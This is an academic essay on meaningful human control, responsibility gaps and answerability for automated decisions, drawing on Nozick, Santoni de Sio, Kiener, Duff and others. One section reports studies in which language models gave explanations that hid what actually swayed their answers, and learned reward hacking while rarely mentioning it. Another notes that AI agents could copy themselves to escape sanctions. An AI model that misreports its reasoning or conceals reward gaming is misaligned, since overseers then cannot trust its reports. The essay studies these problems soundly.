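The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While you make coffee, it starts to rain, and the BBC switches to a recording of last year's final, when Federer also beat Nadal. You return to see Federer serving for the match and turn off the television, sure that he is the champion. Play resumes later and he does win. Your belief is true and well grounded, but it wasn't knowledge.

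Nozick's explanation is that a person S knows a proposition P only if:

1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. if P were not true, S would not believe it;
4. if P were true, S would believe it.

You fail condition 3, because you would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had lost. Conditions 3 and 4 are subjunctive conditionals, which are about what would happen if things were different. Logicians write them as ¬P □→ ¬B(P) and P □→ B(P), where B(P) means that S believes P. The ordinary "if-then" of logic would be too weak, because it counts as true whenever the "if" part is false. Under that reading, the claim that if children were near a target, the drone would detect them would be true of any drone, even a blind one, as long as no children were there.

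Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a system must track both the facts, such as whether there are children at the target, and people's reasons. Their tracking condition is that the system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and machinery separate a person from the effects. If those reasons were different in some morally relevant way, the system would have to act differently. They allow for systems that work with probabilities, and accept that somebody may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be.

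Their best illustration is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies well but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would have to classify wolves and huskies correctly across a great variety of backgrounds, including ones that never come up in practice. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who built the classifier in 2016, deliberately chose pictures that would produce this flaw to test whether explanations would help people notice it. Far more of their test subjects suspected the snow after seeing which parts of a picture the classifier had used.

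A record of correct answers therefore isn't enough for tracking. The snow detector could be right a thousand times in a row without anyone having the control they thought they had.

### Tracing: programmers and commanders

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still hold them responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink knowing they would drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice. Fischer and Ravizza mostly used it for the earlier and later actions of one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to cases with several people and a machine.

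Their tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits in detail but don't feel responsible for how armies use it, because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Even if everyone means well, nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

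This is the most useful idea in the account, because that sort of division is normal in large organisations. The remedy it suggests is to train commanders properly and make programmers aware that people will hold them to account. Training may not be easy, though. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before sending out an autonomous weapon. The list includes its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can obey the law in the place where it would be used, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its human monitors are.

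Nobody can check everything personally. An airliner's collision-avoidance system may steer the plane in a split second, and the pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to have done their jobs. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that the pilot still has a duty, before taking off, to find out or have someone else find out whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips this check is responsible if the system later prevents them from avoiding a crash. If the pilot did check but the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers are responsible. Designers also have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably difficult.

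It is less clear how much the responsible person has to understand. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether they only need to know how the system typically behaves or must have an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. Kozlovski thinks the account leaves this vague on purpose so that it can fit different settings. If the account required expert knowledge, probably nobody could be in meaningful control of a large neural network. Requiring only knowledge of typical behaviour is more realistic, but someone who knew only the snow detector's past results would meet that requirement.

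### What counts as control

A person can take the last step before an attack and still lack control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the weapon to fire, but has neither the information nor the options to do anything else. A well-informed operator also lacks control if they can't react appropriately in the time available.

Humans can also have control with no operator in the loop. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a human must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons, so that they send out an autonomous weapon only where it will do what they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that humans can exercise control from far away and long before an attack, but they doubt that existing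 procedures are enough, since a commander can follow them all and still misjudge the weapon. So the theory supports Turkey's point that human control need not be constant or direct, but it doesn't support leaving the matter to existing practice.

They did think that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks by themselves on a modern battlefield. Such a robot would have to tell civilians from soldiers and from civilians who appear to have joined the fighting. But a system can track better if engineers improve the machine or if somebody simplifies its surroundings. A self-driving car that can't cope with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control on a road that keeps cyclists in a separate lane.

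A system can be under this kind of control and still be bad. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and use it anyway, for an unlawful attack that gains a military advantage. The tracing condition is met because the commander understands both the weapon and their own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the tracking condition is met too, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad ones. The attack would be a deliberate crime, and the commander would clearly be the person to put on trial.

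### Which condition a proof could certify

Only the tracking condition contains the words "demonstrably and verifiably". Formal verification seems well suited to it, because the condition is a subjunctive conditional, which is about cases that might have happened, and a proof covers every case in the model. For example, a verifier could prove that if a nurse lowered the maximum dose on a hospital drug pump at any moment, the pump would never go above the new maximum.

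The proof would show that the pump tracks the nurse's setting. The setting is there because too much of the drug would harm the patient, and the pump tracks that reason only to the extent that the nurse has chosen the right number. Here too, the specification may not fully capture what people meant by it.

The model of the environment matters just as much. If the wolf classifier were verified against a model in which wolves always stand in snow and huskies never do, it would pass by detecting snow, without tracking wolves. To verify tracking, the model has to include the morally important cases, even rare ones, and someone who understands the system's purpose has to identify them.

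Tracing depends on what people understand, which no proof about software can establish. A verifier could show that a weapon never fires without a code from a named officer. This would link every attack to a person, but that person might enter the code whenever prompted, without understanding the weapon. To find out whether an officer understands it, somebody would have to train, question and examine them.

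Verification could make tracing easier to satisfy, though. A general who has to understand a weapon through test statistics must learn everything on Saxon's list. A proof that the weapon stays within a few plainly stated limits would leave less to learn, but the general would still need to know what the proof assumes. Otherwise, the proof could produce the same overconfidence as bad training.

### Whose reasons, and what sort

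The unlawful attack is a problem for the theory. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, but a plan to commit a war crime is hardly a moral reason. If responding to the commander's own aims is enough for tracking, the word "moral" adds nothing to the requirement.

Veluwenkamp (2022) traces problems like this to an ambiguity in "reasons". A motivating reason is whatever moves somebody to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must be about normative reasons because guidance control is. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, namely their cravings, but Fischer and Ravizza's theory excuses them because they can't respond to the good reasons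 for stopping.

On this reading, the weapon in the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition because it would not have responded to the victims' lives, which count as a reason against the attack. But the commander is still clearly responsible, so tracking can't be necessary for responsibility.

Veluwenkamp reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If utilitarianism is true and the only moral reasons are facts about happiness, then everyone has the same reasons. If braking would save a pedestrian, that is equally a reason for the car's driver, its designer and the regulator. So we can't identify which of these people is responsible for what the car does by finding out which normative reasons it tracks. One could reject utilitarianism and similar theories, but that is a lot to give up for a principle of engineering. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who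 is responsible, and to treat tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves.

This seems right, and it matters for the argument from accountability, because the condition a formal check could help to certify does not make anybody responsible. A system could provably respond to every relevant reason and still leave nobody to answer for it, if no single person understood both the system and their own role.

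The original account requires only that the reasons a system follows belong to human beings. They could be an operator's, a programmer's or a legislator's, and a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws even when its passenger doesn't want it to. Santoni de Sio and a colleague later arranged reasons on a "proximity scale", according to how close they are to the action. In an example that Veluwenkamp quotes, a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. The driver also plans to go home, wants to be in bed early, and hopes to do well at work the next day. The intention to leave the motorway is close to the action, the hope of doing well at work is distant from it, and social norms and the aims of lawmakers are more distant still.

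The scale lets designers say which reasons take priority. Kozlovski describes a rule under which a near reason can never override a more distant one, so a car would take over from a driver whose steering was about to cause a collision. The rule is sensible for collisions but seems less attractive elsewhere. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. All the good reasons are against going, but it would be odd for the car to refuse. The case is a fair objection to tracking normative reasons alone, although Veluwenkamp could reply that a person's right to run their own life is itself a normative reason.

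Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often don't single out one option. Someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equal, since a slightly higher salary for the lawyer wouldn't settle the choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason for one option by committing to it. It is hard to see what it would mean for a recruitment system to commit to one of two candidates. When the reasons favour neither candidate, the system can still pick one, but it isn't tracking a reason to prefer her.

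### Four gaps, or a lack of control

So far, "responsible" has had several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps separate them, as an example Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues shows. Herbert, who makes a company's hiring decisions, rejects a Black woman called April because an accredited system advised him to. The system is biased, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and can't see how it reaches its advice.

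- *Culpability gap*: April has suffered discrimination, and it may be that nobody deserves blame for it.
- *Moral accountability gap*: April asks Herbert why he rejected her, and he can say only that the system told him to. Kozlovski compares him to a messenger.
- *Public accountability gap*: if Herbert worked for a government department, a court or a parliamentary committee might get no better answer than April did.
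- *Active responsibility gap*: the people who build, buy and use the system don't see it as their job to look for bias, so nobody prevents the harm.

The culpability gap is about blameworthiness, the moral accountability gap is about answerability, and the public accountability gap is about accountability in Bovens's sense. Active responsibility is forward-looking, and it matters a great deal to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want tracing to provide someone who will try to stop things going wrong, not just someone to blame afterwards.

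No single measure closes all four gaps. A proof that changing an applicant's race or sex would never change the system's advice might have spared April this form of discrimination, but it would not give Herbert an explanation to offer the next person he rejects. An explanation of each recommendation would help Herbert, but it wouldn't make anybody look for bias. According to Kozlovski, Santoni de Sio himself now thinks that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for dealing with the gaps.

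Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some of the harm that machines do is nobody's fault, and where there is fault, it lies indirectly with designers, manufacturers or regulators. They worry instead about a control gap, which arises when a machine's control over its own behaviour falls short of what would keep its risks morally acceptable. Their view is much more favourable to verification, because a proof that rules out the worst behaviour might close a control gap by itself. Anyone who accepts it has less reason to insist on human authority for the sake of accountability, though they might still want it for safety. Veluwenkamp had noted in 2022 that meaningful human control would matter even without responsibility gaps, because the right person should have the control that goes with being responsible.

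### Measuring control, and the charge of vagueness

Engineers have tried to make the two conditions usable. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews work on weapons, cars and healthcare and proposes a general framework. The machine and its user are at the centre, perhaps with a remote supervisor. Designers, manufacturers and the people who train users come next, followed by regulators, government and society. For each system, engineers would identify who can influence it at every level, and how. Calvert also recommends backup safeguards, which the theory had not included.

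For automated driving, Calvert and colleagues proposed a model in 2024 that scores tracing. It rates how far each person who might be involved with the vehicle can exert meaningful control. Such a score could help compare two designs, or show that a car depends on a driver who can't do what the manufacturer expects. It doesn't establish how much control is enough. In the original account, that depends on the context, so a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

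Calvert's framework treats learning as a way to improve control. Users gain experience, and an AI system can learn from past events to behave more acceptably. But the two kinds of learning can work against each other. Like Matthias's lift, a car that changes its behaviour every week may track its passengers' reasons better while tracing gets weaker, because their understanding of the car goes out of date unless somebody keeps them informed.

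Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules for weapons, which Calvert also reviews, are easier to check. Each is an "if–then" rule, in which the "if" describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" states what a human must do. Under "boxed autonomy", a person confines the weapon to an operational box. Under "supervised autonomy", people monitor it at all times and intervene when necessary. Under "denied autonomy", a person controls every critical event. With boxed autonomy, as with the drone that provably stays in a marked zone, a person would still have to choose a box that contains no civilians.

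Many people have complained that meaningful human control is too vague. The United States has called it subjective, according to Liu and Xu. Horowitz and Scharre criticised its continued use without agreement on what it means or a clear way to apply it, and Ekelhof objected that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people apply them. Tracking and tracing partly meet these objections, because they settle the cases of the button-presser and of the divided programmers and commanders, and explain why the snow detector is a problem. But they leave unclear which reasons are relevant, how reliably a system must respond to them, and how much the responsible person must know.

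This vagueness is tolerable in a design principle, since a hospital or carmaker can fill in the details for its own systems and defend them, but it is worse in a treaty if each state can fill them in to suit itself. Calvert reported a consensus that autonomous weapons must at least be predictable, reliable and transparent. A year later, the Geneva negotiators struck out "predictability" and "reliability", among other words. According to In den Bosch's summary, the text they kept includes a requirement that the use and likely effects of these weapons in different circumstances can be understood. That is close to the first half of the tracing condition, but he did not specify who must understand them, or whether it must be the person who will answer for the attack.

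## What it is to answer for a decision, and who can do it

When April asked Herbert why he had rejected her, he could only say that the system told him to. His reply was true, but it hardly counts as answering for the decision. Philosophers who write about answerability have tried to explain what such replies lack.

### Reasons, causes and reports

Suppose Herbert had known more about the software and told April that she scored 41 when the threshold was 50. That would explain the rejection but not justify it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, distinguishes reasons that explain from reasons that justify. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for an explanation, because nobody can justify their height. To answer for something is to give the reasons one thinks justify it, and people are answerable for whatever it makes sense to ask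 them to justify.

Answering for a decision also differs from reporting it as a witness. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), points out that an eyewitness gives a detached account of events, whereas a person who answers explains what moved them to act and what good they saw in doing so. A colleague who watched Herbert click "reject" could describe the click as well as he could, but it would be odd for April to ask that colleague to defend the rejection.

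For Hubbs, the reasons need only purport to justify; they don't have to be good. If Herbert says he defers to the system because it judges candidates better than he does, April may think that a poor excuse, but he is now answering for his reliance on the system.

Smith holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgment about reasons. This includes most of their beliefs and emotions and many of their oversights, even if they never put the judgment into words. A woman who sincerely believes in equality may still find herself treating a person's race as a reason not to hire them, and Smith thinks it makes sense for others to demand that she justify this.

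Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, also ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment, but he considers it only one of three kinds of responsibility. In an example Smith discusses, the mother of a serial killer still cares about him although she judges him worthless. Her love reveals something about her, but Shoemaker thinks she has no justifying reasons to offer for it. He calls this attributability without answerability. He also separates answerability from accountability, which in his sense exposes a person to sanctions and, unlike Bovens's concept, doesn't need a forum. A husband who buys his wife her least favourite flowers every year is answerable for it, but one who has several affairs is accountable as well. Smith replies that both husbands are responsible in the same way, and that the affairs are simply worse. She suspects the mother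 does have reasons for her love, since she probably wouldn't feel this way about a son she had given up at birth.

Smith and Shoemaker agree that answering for a decision means defending a judgment, and for automated decisions this matters more than their disagreement. If they are right, a person who never judged a case has no judgment about it to defend. Herbert can answer for relying on the system, and its designers for how they built it, but perhaps nobody can answer for preferring another candidate to April.

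*Answerability without reasons* disputes the link between answerability and reasons. It argues that calling people to answer is fundamentally about practical standards, and that people are open to criticism because they carry out actions as well as deliberate about them. This view would fit a nurse who chooses the right dose and then mistypes it. She had no reason for the typing error, but her patient can fairly ask her about it.

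### Who may demand an answer

Duff, in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), treats responsibility as a relation in which a person is responsible to somebody, for something, within some practice. A university teacher must answer to students and colleagues for her teaching, but she doesn't owe them, as students and colleagues, an account of her religion or politics unless these affect her work. Similarly, Herbert owes April his reasons because he makes the company's hiring decisions and she applied for a job.

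Gardner (2011), in *Relations of Responsibility*, instead defines responsibility in the basic sense as the ability to answer the question "Why did you do that?" with a true account of one's reasons. Nobody can be owed an ability, but someone may have a right that a person use it. Gardner is wary of claims to such a right because people often demand explanations to bully others or trick them into incriminating themselves. A person asked for an explanation may therefore fairly ask what business it is of the questioner's, even if the questioner is a court.

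Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains what a legitimate demand adds to an ordinary reason. If a man is standing on your foot, you could point out that your pain is bad and that he can end it. That gives him the same sort of reason to move that a bystander has to push him off. Or you could demand that he get off because it is your foot. This makes him answerable to you and gives him a reason that depends on your authority to make the demand, whereas a threat would only give him a reason to avoid being hurt. Darwall thinks anyone who makes such a demand has to assume that the other person can recognise its authority and hold himself to it.

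Demanding an answer also brings obligations. *Responsibility and Reciprocity* (Duff, 2018) argues that if I call you to answer, I must treat you with respect, attend seriously to what you say, and be ready to answer to you in turn. An agency that made applicants justify every line of a form but ignored questions about its own decisions would not meet these obligations.

Duff thinks the right to demand an answer usually comes from an existing relationship, such as friendship or shared citizenship, but Gardner doubts that one is always needed. Gardner's view fits automated decisions better, because the people a system harms have often never dealt with those who built it. Coeckelbergh holds that people can demand an answer because the decision affects them. He calls them "responsibility patients", and allows others to ask on behalf of those who can't ask for themselves.

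On this view, a person must be able to explain the decision to another person, and technical methods for explaining AI systems are a means to that. The person who answers has to work out what the other wants to know, which takes some imagination, but needn't recount every cause. Coeckelbergh also questions whether society should allow automation as fast as high-frequency trading, where it is always too late to ask "Why?"

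Being affected by a decision seems too broad a basis for demanding reasons, however. One of Coeckelbergh's examples is a financial algorithm whose transactions raise food prices. It would affect millions of shoppers, as well as a rival trader who lost money in fair competition, and it is doubtful that all of them can demand the programmer's reasons. A narrower basis, close to what Kiener proposes, would be that the decision harmed someone in a way the decision-maker was supposed to guard against.

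### The lorry driver who did nothing wrong

In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He was driving carefully, his brakes were in order, and he could not have foreseen or prevented the accident. Most people would say that he isn't to blame. Kiener holds that he must nevertheless answer for the child's death, and calls this strict moral answerability. On this view, two conditions are together enough to make a person answerable for a harm:

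- *Causation clause*: the person caused the harm or contributed causally to it.
- *Obligation clause*: the person already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Neither clause mentions fault. Every driver has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, and this driver fulfilled it completely but killed a child anyway. So the parents may ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he has to reply. He might say briefly that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, and perhaps apologise. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it from the police.

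Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives a milder, everyday case. You come home to find your car damaged, and I tell you that I drove into it. You shouldn't blame me yet, because I may have swerved to avoid a boy who ran into the road. But you would expect me to explain, and you could criticise me if I just shrugged and walked off. Duff calls this need to explain answerability, and he distinguishes it from liability, which for him includes blame. If my explanation is good enough, I am answerable for the damage but not liable for it.

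Some British laws work in the same way. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer for it in court whether or not she was careless, but she escapes conviction if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. This is strict answerability without strict liability. A 1964 drugs law, by contrast, imposed strict liability, so a man who reasonably believed he was carrying baking powder was guilty if it turned out to be a banned drug. Duff considers this unjust.

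Kiener's argument for strict answerability builds on another idea of Gardner's, that a reason doesn't disappear when somebody fails to act on it. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and I don't, even with a good excuse, I now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The lorry driver's precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe, and they failed to do so. Kiener asks what the next best thing would now be for the driver.

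The driver would be wrong to call the death bad luck and say it has nothing to do with him. Several philosophers have called such a response callous or appalling, and Kiener thinks it would further harm the parents by treating them with disrespect. If the driver answers their questions, he acknowledges that they have a claim on him and assures them that he cares about the safety of others. Kiener concludes that strict answerability best explains what the driver owes, but admits that his argument is not conclusive.

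Kiener's two clauses explain why the driver owes the parents something that a passenger in the lorry doesn't. The simpler explanation, that a decent person doesn't shrug at a child's death, applies equally to both. A passenger who shrugged would be callous too, but the parents wouldn't expect her to account for the state of the brakes.

Shoemaker explicitly denies that the driver is answerable. As Kiener reports his view, a harm reflects a person's judgment only if they still endorse their reason for acting as they did, or if it makes sense for them to look back and change how they decide. The driver endorses no reason for hitting pedestrians, and since he drove well, he has nothing to change.

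Another objection, which many philosophers accept, is that it is unfair to hold the driver responsible for something he had no chance to avoid. Duff describes the legal version, that a liberal state should punish people only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid punishment. One reply draws on Kiener's distinction between strict answerability and strict liability. The fairness objection is about burdens such as punishment and blame, which the driver can avert by showing that he took care. The only thing he can't avoid is having to give an answer. That isn't always a small burden, for example in a public inquiry, but it seems fair to expect it of people who choose to drive lorries.

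This dispute matters for automated systems because their makers and users are often in the same position as the driver. If Shoemaker is right, people who built and used a system carefully may have nothing to answer for except their decision to use it, but if Kiener is right, they must also answer for the accident.

### The autonomous lorry

Kiener then replaces the driver with software. Many people will have contributed to an accident involving an autonomous lorry, including engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers, safety consultants and the vehicle's user. Matthias would say that none of them had enough control. Kiener's condition requires less control, so anyone who contributed is answerable if they had an obligation to guard against the accident. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses such a vehicle has a general obligation of this kind and more specific ones that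 depend on their job.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a vehicle when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the vehicle accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan are answerable for the whole crash.

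Kiener holds that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. This follows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully, though not solely, responsible. Danaher, by contrast, worried that blame for a robot's actions would be spread thinly over a large team. Kiener allows that blame and compensation may vary with how much a person contributed, and that some people may have a stronger duty to answer than others, but holds that a person is either answerable or not.

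The causation clause does exclude some people. Suppose Dan's settings make the vehicle speed up and crash, and that if they hadn't, a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same. The fault in her system would have guaranteed a crash, but it didn't cause this one, so only Dan has to answer for it.

Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This is also a problem, because nobody can question hundreds of people after every accident, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One remedy is for somebody to take responsibility voluntarily.

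It doesn't seem arbitrary, though, to start with those who know most or had the strongest duty to prevent the harm, and Kiener's remarks about stronger and weaker duties support this. A more serious difficulty is that many answers might together explain little. The parents could hear forty people each say they did their part with due care, and still not know why the lorry hit their child. Kiener could say that the parents would at least have the acknowledgement they were owed. That may be all anyone can offer after a blameless accident, but April would probably want more.

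### Whether a machine could answer

If the people can't explain why a system did something, perhaps the system can. A proof checker can't, because it accepts or rejects proofs without any view about what justifies its verdict. But a language model asked "Why did you do that?" will produce something that looks very much like an answer.

Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a machine can be a moral agent without having a mind. It has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state, adapt its rules, and be able to do good or harm. They called such machines accountable but not responsible, meaning that people can identify a machine as the source of a harm and then repair or delete it. This differs from accountability as Bovens defines it, because people can delete a program without asking it anything.

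Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) makes a better case. Companies and states have aims and policies that may not match those of any one member, and people hold them responsible for what they do. List tentatively suggests that an AI system could also be responsible for its decisions if it can make moral judgments about its choices and control what it does. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers made them moral agents of this sort or someone else had agreed to take on the liability.

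The comparison with a company shows that whoever answers for a decision needn't be a single human being. But a company answers by sending a person, who can consider the question, concede that the company was wrong, and go back to colleagues who can change its policy. List could reply that a machine able to do all this by itself would be at least as able to answer for a decision as the company is. That reply is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether any machine can do these things.

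*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid the question of what machines really are by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies grant for practical purposes and can split up. An AI system might be able to sign contracts and pay damages without having a vote or anyone supposing that it is conscious.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Maritime law dealt with a similar problem long ago. A shipowner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could likewise seize an agent's money or suspend its software. They also borrow from Roman law, which let an owner give a slave a separate fund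 for doing business and limited the owner's liability to that fund. An AI agent might similarly have to hold capital or insurance.

Software can escape sanctions more easily than people can, because a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. One proposed remedy is to register agents and link each one either to a permanent identity or to supervisors and colleagues who share the consequences of its failures.

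This is a sensible way to make sure somebody pays, but it provides liability without answerability, because an arrested ship can't explain itself. Leibo and colleagues note an argument that sanctions could deter AI systems that owned property, since they would have something to lose. On Duff's account of criminal trials, though, being deterrable isn't enough to be answerable. He discusses a psychopath who understands threats but not moral reasons. The law could deter this man, but Duff thinks he can't take part in a trial, because he can't engage with the reasons the court puts to him. Darwall's point about threats leads to the same conclusion.

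Duff also requires a defendant to be capable of responding to reasons both when they act and when they stand trial. This would be hard for AI systems to meet, because a company might replace a model several times between a harmful decision and a hearing. The new version could not answer for the old one, just as Herbert's successor could not say what Herbert had been thinking.

Personhood might also help people avoid answering for decisions. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warned in 2017 that companies could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. Leibo and colleagues reply, in effect, that owners can already hide, and that their proposal is mainly for cases in which no owner can be found. The proposal would have to stay limited to those cases. Otherwise, April might find that Herbert's company had registered its recruitment system as a person and referred all complaints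 to it.

None of this rules out a machine that could answer for its decisions. Duff requires that a defendant standing trial understand the charge, what a conviction would mean, and what would count as an answer. A good language model can discuss all three intelligently, but it is less clear whether the reasons it gives have anything to do with what it did.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

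For Gardner, a responsible agent can give a true account of its reasons. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. They have tested for faithfulness by planting a cause of the output and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and tried to sway their answers. Some questions followed worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often. Other questions came with a remark suggesting a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers, but only one of the 426 such explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned what had swayed the model.

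Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was (A), and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where cheating could earn rewards. The models learned to cheat in over 99% of cases, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

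Such hints are artificial, so Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any. They asked models questions in pairs, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models repeatedly said yes to both and invented different arguments each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Another team at Anthropic directly examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned to explain addition from human writing, separately from learning to do it.

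Other results are more encouraging. In 2025 the research organisation METR tested models with hints too complicated to use without working through them in writing, and the models' reasoning nearly always revealed the hint. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated preferences, for example about how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models were never told these preferences but could report them fairly accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for other kinds of decisions. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiments show that a convincing explanation can be false and that training can make models' explanations more accurate.

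People's explanations of their own choices aren't very faithful either, so if unfaithful explanations disqualified machines from answering for decisions, they would disqualify many people too. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Smith discusses similar findings by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people often make up justifications for their moral views afterwards. Smith replies that a quick intuition can still contain a judgment about reasons.

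A person's answer at least commits them to something. If Herbert tells April that he rejected her because she lacked experience, and next week hires someone with less, she can point out the inconsistency. Even if experience wasn't his real reason, he is now under pressure to act as if it were. A model may generate a reason for April, keep no record of it, and generate a different reason for the next applicant who gets the same decision. Engineers could have the model keep a record of the reasons it gives and train it to be consistent with them, which might matter as much for answerability as faithfulness does.

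If models' explanations became completely faithful, Herbert could tell April what had really counted against her, and the company could find the bias and remove it. But a faithful explanation only describes what caused a decision. An accurate report that April's race had lowered her score would not justify the score. Somebody would still have to say which factors ought to count, and defend that choice to her.

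People sometimes need something other than information. The lorry driver owes the parents an answer even if they already know every detail of the accident, because they are entitled to his acknowledgement and his assurance that he takes their child's life seriously. A model can easily produce an apology, but for that to count as an answer, the model would at least have to act differently afterwards because of what it had acknowledged. Researchers could test for that without first settling whether the model is conscious.

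## The case for proofs and records as a form of accountability

Herbert could mislead April about why he rejected her, and a language model could give her a false explanation without anyone intending it. Proofs and records avoid this problem because people can check them without trusting the decision-maker. They are useful because much of what people want from accountability is protection against favouritism, arbitrary treatment and cover-ups. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue that software can offer some of this protection even when its rules have to stay secret.

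### Committing to a rule in advance

Kroll and colleagues call their aim procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker must apply the same rule to everyone and set it before knowing whose cases will come up.

Publishing the source code wouldn't prove this. A taxpayer who read all of a tax office's code still wouldn't know whether the office had used it on their return, or whether an official had singled them out. Publishing the signs of fraud the office looks for would also help tax cheats avoid them, and publishing the tax returns too would expose people's finances.

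Suppose instead that the office proceeds as follows:

1. Before any returns arrive, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule for choosing whom to audit. This is a short piece of data that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the rule from it, and the office can't later open it to reveal a different rule.
2. The office applies the rule to each return, and publishes one commitment to the return and another to the result.
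3. With these it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the rule in the first envelope, applied to the return in the second, gives the result in the third.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and see that they all refer to the same first envelope. If a taxpayer sues, a court can order the office to open the envelopes.

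The third step matters because an office could seal nonsense in an envelope or refuse to open it. People might not discover this misbehavior until a court case, and even then they wouldn't know what the office had done. The zero-knowledge proof shows from the start that the envelopes contain what they should.

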